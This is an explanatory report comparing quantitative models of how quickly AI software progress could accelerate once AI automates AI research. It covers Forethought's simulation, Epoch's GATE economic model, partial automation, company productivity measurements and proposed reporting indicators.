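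He disagreed that the paper contained no evidence about the size of an explosion. He pointed out that r may already be below 1, and that a gain of 10 orders of magnitude would exceed the total efficiency gains ever seen in many technologies. Both are reasons to expect progress to fade early, but neither shows where the limits are. His better evidence on the limits was the gap between AI training and human learning, and the few items beyond that gap that readers can check. He agreed that the true uncertainty was larger than his range, which should raise the probability of very dramatic explosions, and he added warnings to the paper. He also thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

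Widening the range would affect the chance of the largest explosions more than the chance of moderate ones. Davidson reran the simulation with the top of the range raised from 10 to 16 OOMs beyond human learning. The chance of three years of overall AI progress happening in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress happening in one year rose from about 15% to roughly 25%.

### Room for five orders of magnitude

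If the limits on software improvement were less than 5 OOMs away, the threshold could not be reached, whatever the other parameters. Forethought's range excludes this only because Forethought adds at least 4 OOMs for improvement beyond human learning. If human learning were already close to the best possible, the total would be 2 to 6 OOMs, and most of that range is below the 5 OOMs needed.

If the limits are 6 OOMs away, reaching the threshold is possible, but r has to start high or stay high. If r starts at 1.2 and declines steadily, progress slows so much near the limits that five OOMs take years. If r starts at 3.6, five OOMs take about three months.

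Once the ceiling is above about 11 OOMs, other parameters matter more than its exact height. With r starting at 1.2, removing a 16-OOM ceiling would save only three months. With r fixed at 0.8, gaining five OOMs would take almost three years even with no ceiling. If the initial jump were fourfold instead of eightfold, every duration in the table would double.

Davidson and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that a software explosion would slow after about 3 orders of magnitude, and also fairly plausible that it would continue for 6 or more; only the second outcome would reach the threshold.

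## Epoch's GATE model of AI and the economy

Unlike the models discussed so far, which follow a single AI company, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) covers the whole world economy, including the supply of chips. Epoch describes the model in *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) and also published an interactive version that anyone can run with their own settings. By default, GATE caps software improvement at 10,000 times the 2025 level, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs), so no run with that setting can reach the 5-OOM threshold. Even with a higher cap, GATE would not model the software feedback loop, because its software research depends on money rather than AI researchers.

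In GATE, an imaginary planner divides world output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to maximize the lifetime welfare of a typical household.

### How investment becomes compute

GATE defines effective compute as Q × S, where Q is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year and S is software efficiency, set to 1 at the start of 2025. The planner can raise Q by buying chips, and can also pay for research that improves hardware efficiency, the number of operations each dollar buys. By default, hardware efficiency grows by 27.5% a year at first and can rise by at most five orders of magnitude.

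Better chip designs help only chips bought afterwards, while better software improves every chip already installed. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised this distinction as realistic.

Expanding the stock of chips quickly is expensive. If the planner buys new compute equal to a share u of the existing stock within a year, the default settings multiply its price by

((1 + 2u)^4 − 1) / (8u)

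The 2 is roughly the number of years it takes to build a chip factory. Epoch chose an exponent of 4 because it judges the chip supply chain to be much harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which economists usually assume an exponent of 2. Its range for the exponent is 3 to 5.

| New compute in one year, relative to the existing stock | Price multiple, exponent 3 | Exponent 4 (default) | Exponent 5 |
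|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 1,000% | 150 | 2,400 | 41,000 |

GATE assumes that 30% of chips wear out each year, so even keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the basic price. These costs would not directly slow a software explosion, since it needs no new chips, but they would make it hard to relieve a shortage of compute for experiments by buying more chips.

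### How compute automates work

The planner uses part of the effective compute to train AI and the rest to run it. GATE adds up all the training as if it were one continuous run. Running a model for longer can partly replace training, by default up to the equivalent of 316 times as much training.

The share of the world's work that AI can do depends only on this adjusted amount of training. It stays at 10% until training reaches about 10^30.6 effective operations. After that, each tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5. Epoch took the 10^36.5 figure from an estimate based on the human brain and evolution, and considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 possible.

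Trained AI then supplies "digital workers". The number working on a task is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute one worker needs, which ranges from 10^15 effective operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest.

With the default settings, software alone could hardly automate the economy. GATE starts with chips that perform about 10^28 operations a year. If those chips never wore out, were used only for training, and ran software at its ceiling from the first day, they would need a hundred years to reach full automation. With a ceiling of 10^8, the top of the paper's range, they would need about four days.

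### How automation feeds back into investment

World output is

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital, A is the general level of technology and W combines the work done on all tasks. A stays constant. To calculate W, GATE uses the same type of formula that Whitfill and Wu used for labour and compute, with ρ at −0.65. That gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61 between tasks, so the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the whole economy.

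The feedback loop in GATE runs through the whole economy. Automation raises output, which lets the planner spend more on chips and research. The additional effective compute automates more tasks, which raises output again.

### The law for software

GATE uses Jones's equation for software, with two changes. Research effort is annual spending, I, and a final factor slows progress near the ceiling:

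growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−β) × (1 − x)

Here θ is a constant that sets the initial pace, and x is the share of the distance to the ceiling already covered, measured in orders of magnitude. GATE's symbol for the difficulty exponent β is φ. GATE lowers the growth rate itself as software approaches the ceiling, so halfway there, progress is half as fast as it would otherwise be. Forethought's model instead lowers the returns to research.

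These are the default values in Epoch AI's online documentation:

| Parameter | Default |
|---|---|
| Returns to software research (λ/β) | 1.25 |
| Exponent on spending (λ) | 0.14 |
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 10,000 times the 2025 level |
| Initial spending | $5 billion a year |
| Initial growth of software efficiency | 70% a year |

The spending exponent starts from an estimate of 0.4 for human researchers, which comes from the chess program Stockfish. Epoch multiplied this estimate by 0.35 because part of any extra spending goes into higher prices, such as salaries.

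The documentation and the paper disagree about β. In the documentation, returns of 1.25 and a λ of 0.14 imply a β of 0.112. The paper instead calculates β as 0.4/1.25, or 0.32, which makes the returns to spending only 0.14/0.32, or 0.44. The paper's version is more coherent, because if spending ten times as much buys only about twice as much research, the returns to spending must be lower than the returns to research effort. But the paper's version puts GATE's returns well below the threshold of 1, while the documentation puts them above it.

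The initial growth rate is lower than most baselines used elsewhere. Epoch chose a doubling time of about 16 months, or growth of about 70% per year, because progress towards automating all work is probably slower than progress on narrow benchmarks. However, the paper puts 0.7 directly into the continuous equation, which gives a doubling every 12 months.

Epoch considered three arguments about the ceiling on software progress. A theoretical minimum for the size of an image classifier suggested that a leading model could have been trained with ten orders of magnitude less compute. A comparison with the computation in a human's first 30 years suggested about 12 orders of magnitude of room. Software had also improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch thought it more likely than not that it would improve by another four. Epoch set the default at four, though a better-than-even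 chance of at least four implies a higher median. The paper allows a ceiling between 50 and 10^8 times the 2025 level, and the documentation goes up to 10^12.

### Money instead of AI researchers

The paper says that using total spending avoids the need to track human and AI labour separately. It also says that users can choose a lower λ to represent research limited by human labour, and that spending becomes a more natural measure as AI takes over research. But λ stays constant throughout a run, and GATE leaves out the direct loop in which better software gets more research from the same budget.

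With a fixed research budget, software progress in GATE always slows down. Better software can speed up research only by raising economic output.

This indirect loop is weak on fixed hardware. Suppose AI has automated every task and ordinary capital stays fixed too. Doubling software doubles the number of digital workers, which raises output by 2^0.65, or 57%. If the planner spends a constant share of output on software research, the growth rate before the ceiling factor is

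constant × S^(0.65λ − β)

Progress accelerates only if 0.65 × λ/β is above 1. It is 0.81 with the documentation's returns and 0.28 with the paper's.

If ordinary capital grew as fast as output, the 0.65 would become 1, and the returns given in the documentation would be high enough for software progress to accelerate. Even then, each doubling of software would raise the pace of progress by only 2%. Software would have to double 36 times for the pace to double, but it reaches the default ceiling after about 13 doublings.

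Users can still produce a surge in software progress by greatly raising research spending. If they set λ to 1, returns to 3 and the ceiling to 10^8, all of which Epoch considers possible, and set software research spending to a tenth of 2025 world output, the equation gives five orders of magnitude of progress in about two months. The surge comes from the 2,200-fold increase in the research budget, so it would happen even if AI did none of the research, as long as human researchers could use the extra money.

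GATE can therefore show very fast software progress but not a software intelligence explosion, so it is poor evidence against one. Two members of its team, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, doubted such an explosion because experiments need compute. GATE doesn't test that argument, because its software equation has no separate term for experiments.

### The default run

Epoch reported in a web announcement, also titled *GATE* (2025), that with the default settings the planner immediately assigns 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Epoch calls this unrealistic. The planner invests so much because it knows from the start that AI will eventually automate everything, and it can coordinate the whole world's investment to make that happen sooner.

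In GATE, investment in compute alone may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch published the model. Most tasks become automatable within two decades. While automation is under way, the world economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its historical 3% a year, and it grows fastest when AI can do most tasks. In the default scenario, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

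Software efficiency over time depends on how much the planner spends on software research, but the low exponent keeps it within a fairly narrow range. The next table shows the results for constant levels of spending, calculated with the documentation's values.

| Annual spending on software research | Years to gain one OOM | Two OOMs | Three OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 4.3 | 12 | 30 |
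| $1 trillion | 2.1 | 5.9 | 14 |
| $20 trillion | 1.4 | 3.9 | 9.4 |

With the paper's β of 0.32, the first row would be 5.7, 23 and 84 years. Even if the planner spent the entire AI budget on software, a 1,000-fold gain would take most of a decade. Spending all of the world's 2025 output would speed up software progress only about fourfold. Even if there were no ceiling and ideas never got harder to find, a gain of five orders of magnitude in one year would require a 16-fold speed-up, and a budget of about 22,000 times world output.

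The default run's rapid growth must therefore depend heavily on hardware. At the start, AI is about eight orders of magnitude short of the training needed for full automation, and software can provide at most four of those. The rest has to come from more chips, better chips and a larger share of compute for training.

### What changes when the assumptions change

Epoch cites estimates between 0.5 and 3 for the returns to software research. With λ at 0.14, a 1,000-fold improvement makes new ideas harder to find, which slows progress to 14% of its initial pace if the returns are 0.5, 46% if they are 1.25, and 72% if they are 3. The ceiling then cuts each of these percentages to a quarter of its value. Epoch reports that most tasks still become automatable within two decades when the returns to hardware and software research are modest.

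The parameter for how well tasks can replace each other matters much more for output than for software. Suppose AI can do some tasks in unlimited amounts, people move to the remaining tasks, and capital stays fixed. Compared with an economy without AI, output rises as follows.

| Substitution parameter ρ | AI does half of all tasks | AI does 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.7 times | 6 times |
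| −0.65 (default) | 3.1 times | 45 times |
| −0.2 | 15 times | 7,900 times |

If people could not change tasks, the 45-fold increase would be only tenfold. But increasing the software research budget 45-fold makes software progress only 1.7 times as fast, and increasing it 7,900-fold makes progress 3.5 times as fast, so GATE can produce an economic explosion without anything like a software explosion.

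A higher adjustment-cost exponent mostly limits sudden growth in the stock of chips. Software improvements avoid these costs, so this makes software research more attractive to the planner, but the exponent of 0.14 on spending limits how much faster that research can go.

In Epoch's experience, the most important parameters are the amount of training needed for full automation, the point at which automation begins to rise, and the returns to hardware and software research. Epoch planned a formal sensitivity analysis to check this.

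### Similar returns, different results

GATE's documentation gives a return to software research of 1.25, almost the same as Forethought's median of 1.2, but the two models differ in nearly everything else that determines the speed of progress.

| | Forethought | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | AI labour and compute for experiments | Money |
| Jump when AI takes over research | 8 times | None |
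| Effect of better software on research | Direct | Only through output |
| Doubling time of training efficiency at the start | 6 months, before the jump | 12 to 16 months |
| Room for improvement | 6 to 16 OOMs after full automation of AI research | 4 OOMs after 2025 |

GATE's estimates can give a very different result if the equation includes AI researchers directly. Epoch's λ for research labour is 0.4 before the reduction for prices, and the paper's β is 0.32. If research effort grows in proportion to software, the pace of progress doubles after 12.5 doublings of software, compared with about 10 doublings of training efficiency at Forethought's medians. Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour would speed up research by a factor of 900^0.4, or about 15, which matches the speed-up from Forethought's growth model.

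Starting from GATE's initial growth rate, software would then gain about 3.2 orders of magnitude in the first year, limited by the default ceiling. Without a ceiling, it would gain five orders of magnitude in about eight and a half months. This calculation leaves out compute for experiments and the time to train new models, so it is not a forecast. But it uses Epoch's estimates of the exponents, and the threshold becomes reachable once AI does the research and there is no ceiling.

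GATE's time steps are also too long to model a fast software loop. The planner makes one set of decisions a year, while the 5-OOM threshold requires a doubling every 22 days. Epoch says GATE is likely to make poor predictions near and after full automation. For example, the planner stops training once AI can do every human task, because GATE assigns no value to abilities beyond human ones. GATE also has no separate date for the automation of AI research, which is where Forethought's simulation begins and which could happen well before AI automates the whole economy.

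### Limitations and reception

Some of GATE's omissions make growth too slow. The general level of technology stays constant, so AI never speeds up research in fields such as medicine or materials. The developers left this effect out partly because it would often produce hyperbolic growth, which their method of finding the best plan can't easily handle. Other omissions make growth too fast, because GATE ignores shortages of training data and assumes that AI can replace people at physical work without robots or other additional equipment.

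Measuring all AI progress by effective compute also leaves out limits on very large training runs. The paper cites research suggesting that moving data between chips could severely limit runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even with software at its default ceiling, full automation would need about 10^30 physical operations, within that range.

The assumption of a single well-informed planner is more questionable for investment than for software. Real companies compete, don't know how far automation will go, and capture only part of the benefit from their research. GATE has optional settings that make the planner uncertain about whether full automation is possible or make research less rewarding, and both reduce investment.

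The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reacted with disbelief to the 23% growth figure. Golub was much more positive and expected GATE's treatment of technological progress to become a benchmark for detailed economic work on AI. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) defended a moderately optimistic reading. They contrasted the economist Daron Acemoglu's expectation that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with forecasts of more than 30% growth a year. They argued that GATE produces a surge in growth more easily than expected.

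GATE's program may also fail to find the best plan. The model has no exact solution, so the program starts with a guess and improves it step by step, which can end at a plan that is better only than similar plans. The paper's appendix still contains a drafting note about adding an explanation of how the program avoids this, but no explanation follows. The interactive version checks whether a much simpler plan would do better, which would reveal some of these failures.

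About a year after GATE's release, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* described the model as having more than forty parameters, a clunky solver and optional settings that can make it especially unstable. By then, Epoch was testing AI systems by having them rebuild the interactive version of GATE from the paper and the original web page.

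## Partial automation and the speed-ups measured so far

Forethought's main simulation starts on the day AI takes over all of AI research. In practice, companies are handing the work to AI piece by piece. Gradual automation weakens the feedback loop, because the tasks that people still do limit how much AI can help, and early AI systems use up easy improvements before full automation arrives. It also lets researchers look for the loop in company data.

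### What the remaining human tasks do

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI takes over 90 of them and does that work instantly. The project now takes ten hours, so people can finish ten projects in the time one used to take. If AI then becomes a thousand times better at the tasks it already does, the speed-up is still tenfold. The speed-up rises only when AI takes over more tasks, and the last tasks matter most. It is twofold when AI does half the work, tenfold at 90%, and a hundredfold at 99%.

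Even the tenfold figure holds only if everyone can move to the remaining tasks. If the remaining work is choosing experiments and only a few senior researchers do it well, the programmers whose work AI has taken over add little. Experiments also need compute. With Forethought's median exponents, ten times the research labour makes software progress only 2 to 3.2 times as fast, depending on whether the extra labour acts like more researchers or faster ones. But abundant AI labour can partly replace the human tasks, for example by preparing and checking many versions of an experiment so that choosing the right one matters less.

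If AI's share of the work stops at 90% and nothing can replace the remaining human work, better software no longer adds research effort and the feedback loop stops. New ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over tasks. With Forethought's median r of 1.2, the human share of the work would have to shrink by at least 44% each time software doubles. At that rate, it would fall from 10% to 1% within four doublings, which take a year at the pace Forethought assumes for recent progress.

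The requirement is weaker if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Progress then accelerates once AI does more than 1/r of the work, or 83%, even if people keep doing the rest indefinitely. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

Current AI systems are uneven at research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

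Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress speeds up while AI improves that process, then stalls. They think AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where checking takes many, as with new architectures.

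### Forethought's gradual variant

Forethought acknowledges that its main simulation overestimates the size of an explosion because it ignores the gains that earlier AI would have made. If full automation makes research 30 times as fast, the AI available just before full automation may already have made it ten times as fast, leaving software closer to its limits. To correct for this, Forethought ran a variant in which AI's boost to research starts at 10% and grows steadily for five years.

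| | Sudden automation | Gradual automation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from automation | 2 to 32 times, at once | 1.1 times, rising to between 2 and 32 |
| Median r at the start (range) | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 1.7 (0.57 to 5.1) |
| Distance to the limits at the start | 6 to 16 OOMs | 9 to 19 OOMs |
| Chance of three years of AI progress in one year | 56% | 59% |
| Chance of ten years in one year | 17% | 32% |
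| Chance of ten years in four months | 12% | 24% |

The correction made the explosion larger, "presumably" because the variant uses higher values for r and for the distance to the limits, according to Forethought. The main simulation subtracts 0.5 from r to allow for progress before full automation, and the variant omits this deduction because it simulates that progress. The variant also starts when software is less advanced, so Forethought adds three orders of magnitude to the distance to the limits.

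If that were all, the two versions should roughly agree once the variant reaches the point where the main simulation begins, and they nearly do. After three orders of magnitude, the variant's median r has fallen from 1.7 to about 1.34, compared with 1.2 in the main simulation, and both have 11 orders of magnitude left.

A bigger reason seems to be that the variant applies the full feedback loop from the first day. Its equations have each doubling of software speed up research as if AI already did all of it, although AI is supposed to add only 10% at first. They then add the boost from automation on top, so the variant appears to count AI's contribution twice. With median values, the equations give five orders of magnitude in about a year and a half, when the boost has reached only about 3 of its eventual 8. The fastest twelve months contain nearly eight orders of magnitude.

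The 32% is therefore poor evidence that gradual automation leads to a larger explosion. A consistent version would strengthen the feedback only as AI took over more of the research, and would probably give a lower figure. The variant also doesn't hold hardware fixed, because Forethought attributes the growing boost to a 4,096-fold increase in compute over the five years.

### Feedback between software, hardware and the economy

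Partial automation may be enough for an explosion if AI speeds up several kinds of research at once. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies an "innovation network", in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, which can then improve both chips and software. In a second feedback loop, research raises economic output, which pays for more research.

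Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this requires each dollar spent on running AI models to ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

A simplified network with only software and hardware research shows why a little automation in a second field can matter so much. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI does in each field. If the number of AI workers grows in proportion to both software and hardware efficiency, and tasks can replace each other with an elasticity of 1, progress accelerates when

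f(software) × r(software) + f(hardware) × r(hardware) > 1

Here r leaves out compute for experiments. Suppose r is 0.8 for software. Fully automating software research would then not be enough on its own to produce an intelligence explosion. If r for hardware is 5, Davidson's estimate for graphics processors, AI would need to do only 4% of hardware research to make up the difference. If r for hardware is 2, it would need to do 10%.

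Davidson, Halperin and colleagues get a similar result from a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a "singularity", where the equations give infinite values. They find that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough, but nobody knows how fast it will advance.

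This is evidence for an explosion in the wider economy but only weak evidence for a software explosion. The hardware loop depends on new chips, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would not benefit from it.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as a state in which AI systems can accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. This can happen while people still do part of the research, and it doesn't require an intelligence explosion, which they define as progress becoming infinite.

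To test whether AI has reached this state, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores. Their condition is

(λ/β) × u × c > 1

Here u is the rise in research effort, in log units, when AI gains one point on the index. The last factor, c, is the number of points AI gains when training efficiency rises by one log unit, or 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues set c at 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points.

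They set λ/β at 1 because training efficiency and research effort, which includes staff and compute for experiments, have both been growing about threefold a year. The loop can then sustain itself if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. At that level, each point of capability produces enough extra research effort to yield another point.

One estimate of the actual value of u compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. By April 2026, when Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required roughly a 12-fold gain.

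They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger. Chan and colleagues agree that gains have not reached that threshold and think newer systems are likely approaching it.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, each point of capability leads to a little under 0.6 of another point. If outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate, the loop would eventually make software progress more than twice as fast as those inputs could sustain alone. If those inputs stayed fixed, progress would slow down.

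The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to people's work. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling its productivity raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point. Staff also used AI much more by the end of the period, so some of the gain came from running more AI rather than from better models. The fourfold figure and the 16 points also refer to different models.

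However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain over those four would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast training efficiency has been improving. The next table varies only that rate and keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year.

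| Yearly gain in training efficiency | λ/β | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

All four rates have some support. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 2.5-fold for pretraining at frontier scale, Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold, and Anson Ho of Epoch estimated tenfold for all software improvements in 2026. The 9% is almost exactly at the threshold at sixfold and above it at tenfold. The finding that the loop can't yet sustain itself therefore depends as much on a slow baseline as on the measured benefit of AI.

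### How much research spending goes to AI workers

Cunningham and colleagues also propose a way to estimate u without asking staff about their productivity. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the share they spend on running AI researchers reflects how much those researchers contribute. Then

u = γ × (share of research spending that goes to running AI)

where γ (gamma) measures how much one more point of capability is worth compared with running more copies of the same AI. Estimates from a 2023 study of trade-offs between training and running models put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so each point is worth about 15 to 30% more AI labour.

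If γ is 0.3, AI would have to account for about half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself. If γ is 0.15, the loop would fall just short of sustaining itself even if AI accounted for all the spending. These figures are rough, because the study is old and the formula ignores that better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run. But they suggest that AI would have to do a large part of the research before the loop could sustain itself, and that an outsider with access to a company's accounts could tell in advance that this point was approaching.

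No company has published the share of its research compute that it uses to run AI for internal coding. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at or below 1%, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show how large it has become.

Because AI labour is one of the inputs to research, this increase means that effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If training efficiency isn't improving faster as well, λ/β has fallen below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. Cunningham and colleagues ignore the recent surge partly because their estimate of efficiency growth, from 2024, predates it.

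### What the companies have measured

Most other evidence comes from AI companies measuring their own work.

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision | 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 |
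| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eightfold, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often AI made better research decisions than people | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding | 100-fold in six months |

Of these figures, the 26% is closest to the share of automated tasks in the models. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the remaining work, so the true gain could be larger. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April, AI was doing a much smaller share of the work with that little supervision, so nearly all of the gain would have had to come from AI helping people.

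The figures for code are harder to interpret because AI may write more lines than a person would need for the same job, and writing code is only one part of research. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant to the disagreement about research taste, but it tests single decisions rather than the long sequence of choices in a project.

Self-reports can also be wrong by a wide margin. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. In a 2025 METR study, AI reduced the productivity of experienced open-source developers. That study used much older models, but it is a reason not to assume that the gains are as large as people think.

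The pace of software progress is the most important measure for the feedback loop. With Forethought's exponents, a real fourfold gain in research labour would make progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. This suggests that the gains have been smaller than staff believe, or that extra research takes time to produce better models. Progress may also have been mismeasured, because the efficiency trend depends on estimates of training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues note are uncertain for the period since 2024.

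Faster algorithmic progress might not speed up everything AI can do equally. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. A company could automate much of its optimisation work and see its AI improve quickly at coding and mathematics but slowly in areas that are harder to test. AI could keep improving its own algorithms with the narrow skills alone, at least until it reached a problem that needed the broader ones.

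### When spending on compute joins the loop

The calibration holds outside inputs fixed, but AI companies use revenue and investment to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give a broader condition that adds these economic loops to the software loop. They have not yet estimated it, but their existing figures allow a rough calculation.

If the software loop supplies a little under 0.6 of the required 1, the economic loops must supply the rest. If the only economic loop is that better AI raises the budget for training compute, each extra point of capability would need to increase that budget by about 6 or 7%. That seems attainable, since revenue at leading AI companies has been growing around threefold a year. However, capability is only one reason for that growth, and investors still provide much of the money.

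AI progress could begin to sustain its own acceleration well before software progress alone could do so on fixed hardware. An observer would need to know how much of any speed-up in AI progress came from new chips before treating it as evidence of a software explosion.

### Which indicators would fix the inputs

Companies could publish several figures that correspond directly to uncertain parameters in the models. Cunningham et al. and Chan et al. ask for many of these figures.

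| Indicator | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | The current growth of training efficiency |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI, over several years | The growth of research effort, and from it λ/β |
| Productivity of researchers randomly assigned to use newer or older models | How much one more point of capability adds to research effort |
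| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How far automation has gone |
| Efficiency gains at several scales of compute | How much progress would continue on fixed hardware |

Spending figures would need to be adjusted for prices, because compute prices fall quickly while wages do not. Staff figures should separate researchers from engineers and junior from senior staff, since AI may replace some of these groups much sooner than others.

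Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an easy way to study whether labour can replace compute. A company could ask its research managers how much faster progress would be with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. With Forethought's median exponents, the answers would be 23%, 23% and 52% faster. If the speed-up from doubling both were larger than the product of the other two, a shortage of either labour or compute would be limiting the gain from adding the other, and σ would be below 1. The managers would still be guessing, but about changes close to their own experience, whereas Forethought asked researchers to imagine 900 times as much labour.

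Voluntary reporting has left large gaps. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. They propose that companies send standard reports to governments and outside auditors, and they call for public funding for independent measurement.

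## The models compared on five orders of magnitude in a year

The main models report their results in different units. Forethought counts years of AI progress, the AI Futures Project forecasts dates for milestones, and GATE mostly projects economic output. None gives the probability of reaching five orders of magnitude in a year, so we must convert their results, and for one model the answer depends on which conversion we choose.

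### Forethought's simulation

Forethought ran its model many times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run used four inputs:

- an initial speed-up between 2 and 32
- returns to research effort (r) between 0.4 and 3.6
- a value of λα between 0.15 and 0.6
- a distance to the limits of software between 6 and 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate

Forethought drew the first three parameters from log-uniform distributions and the distance from a uniform one. It drew r and λα independently because the best historical evidence is about r. For a given r, a higher λα implies a higher difficulty exponent.

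| Overall AI progress | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

In Forethought's units, software has been doubling every three months and supplying half of all AI progress, so a year of overall progress equals eight doublings of software. Each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, so five orders of magnitude of training efficiency equal 33.2 doublings of software, or about 4.2 years of overall progress.

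Forethought also equates a year of overall progress with a tenfold gain in effective compute, so five orders of magnitude would be five years of progress. The two figures differ because Forethought rounds a tenfold gain up to four doublings, which is a 16-fold gain. With either figure, the chance of reaching the threshold is between 18% and 57%.

The four-month results narrow this range. A run that makes three years of progress in four months gains 24 doublings of software, and needs only nine more in the remaining eight months to reach the threshold. Nearly all of these runs should reach it unless they are already close to the limits, so the chance of reaching the threshold is probably at least 40%. Interpolating between the two one-year figures on a log scale gives about 46%.

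Forethought says that nobody should trust the exact numbers, but it concludes more broadly that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast. Progress would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works, because that would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement.

### The median run

With all four inputs at their medians, the model is near the threshold. The initial speed-up is 8, so the first doubling of software takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days. The limits are 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings, and r starts at 1.2 and falls by about 0.014 with each doubling.

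In a hand calculation from Forethought's published pseudocode, software doubles 35.5 times in twelve months, compared with 32 times if the pace had stayed at its initial level. In training efficiency, that is 5.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4.8, and the run passes five after almost 11 months. Each doubling is shorter than the last until r drops below 1, after about 15 doublings, when one takes three-quarters as long as the first. They then get longer, and the 35th takes 38% longer than the first.

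In this run, the feedback loop adds only half an OOM in the first year. Nearly all the progress comes from the initial jump.

The result is so close to the threshold that it depends on how we convert the distance to the limits into doublings of software. Forethought gives this distance as both 11 years and 11 OOMs, and 11 OOMs of training efficiency are 73 doublings of software. With 73 doublings instead of 88, the run gains 4.9 OOMs in a year, just below the threshold of five.

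### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows how the median run's 5.3 OOMs change as each input changes on its own, using the same hand calculation. The first four rows use the ends of Forethought's ranges. Forethought didn't vary the last two inputs in its simulation.

| Input | Less favourable value | OOMs in a year | More favourable value | OOMs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 1.4 | 32 | 8.0 |
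| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 13 |
| Distance to the limits | 6 years | 4.1 | 16 years | 6.3 |
| λα, with r unchanged | 0.15 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Earlier doubling time of training efficiency | 9 months | 3.9 | 4.5 months | 6.2 |
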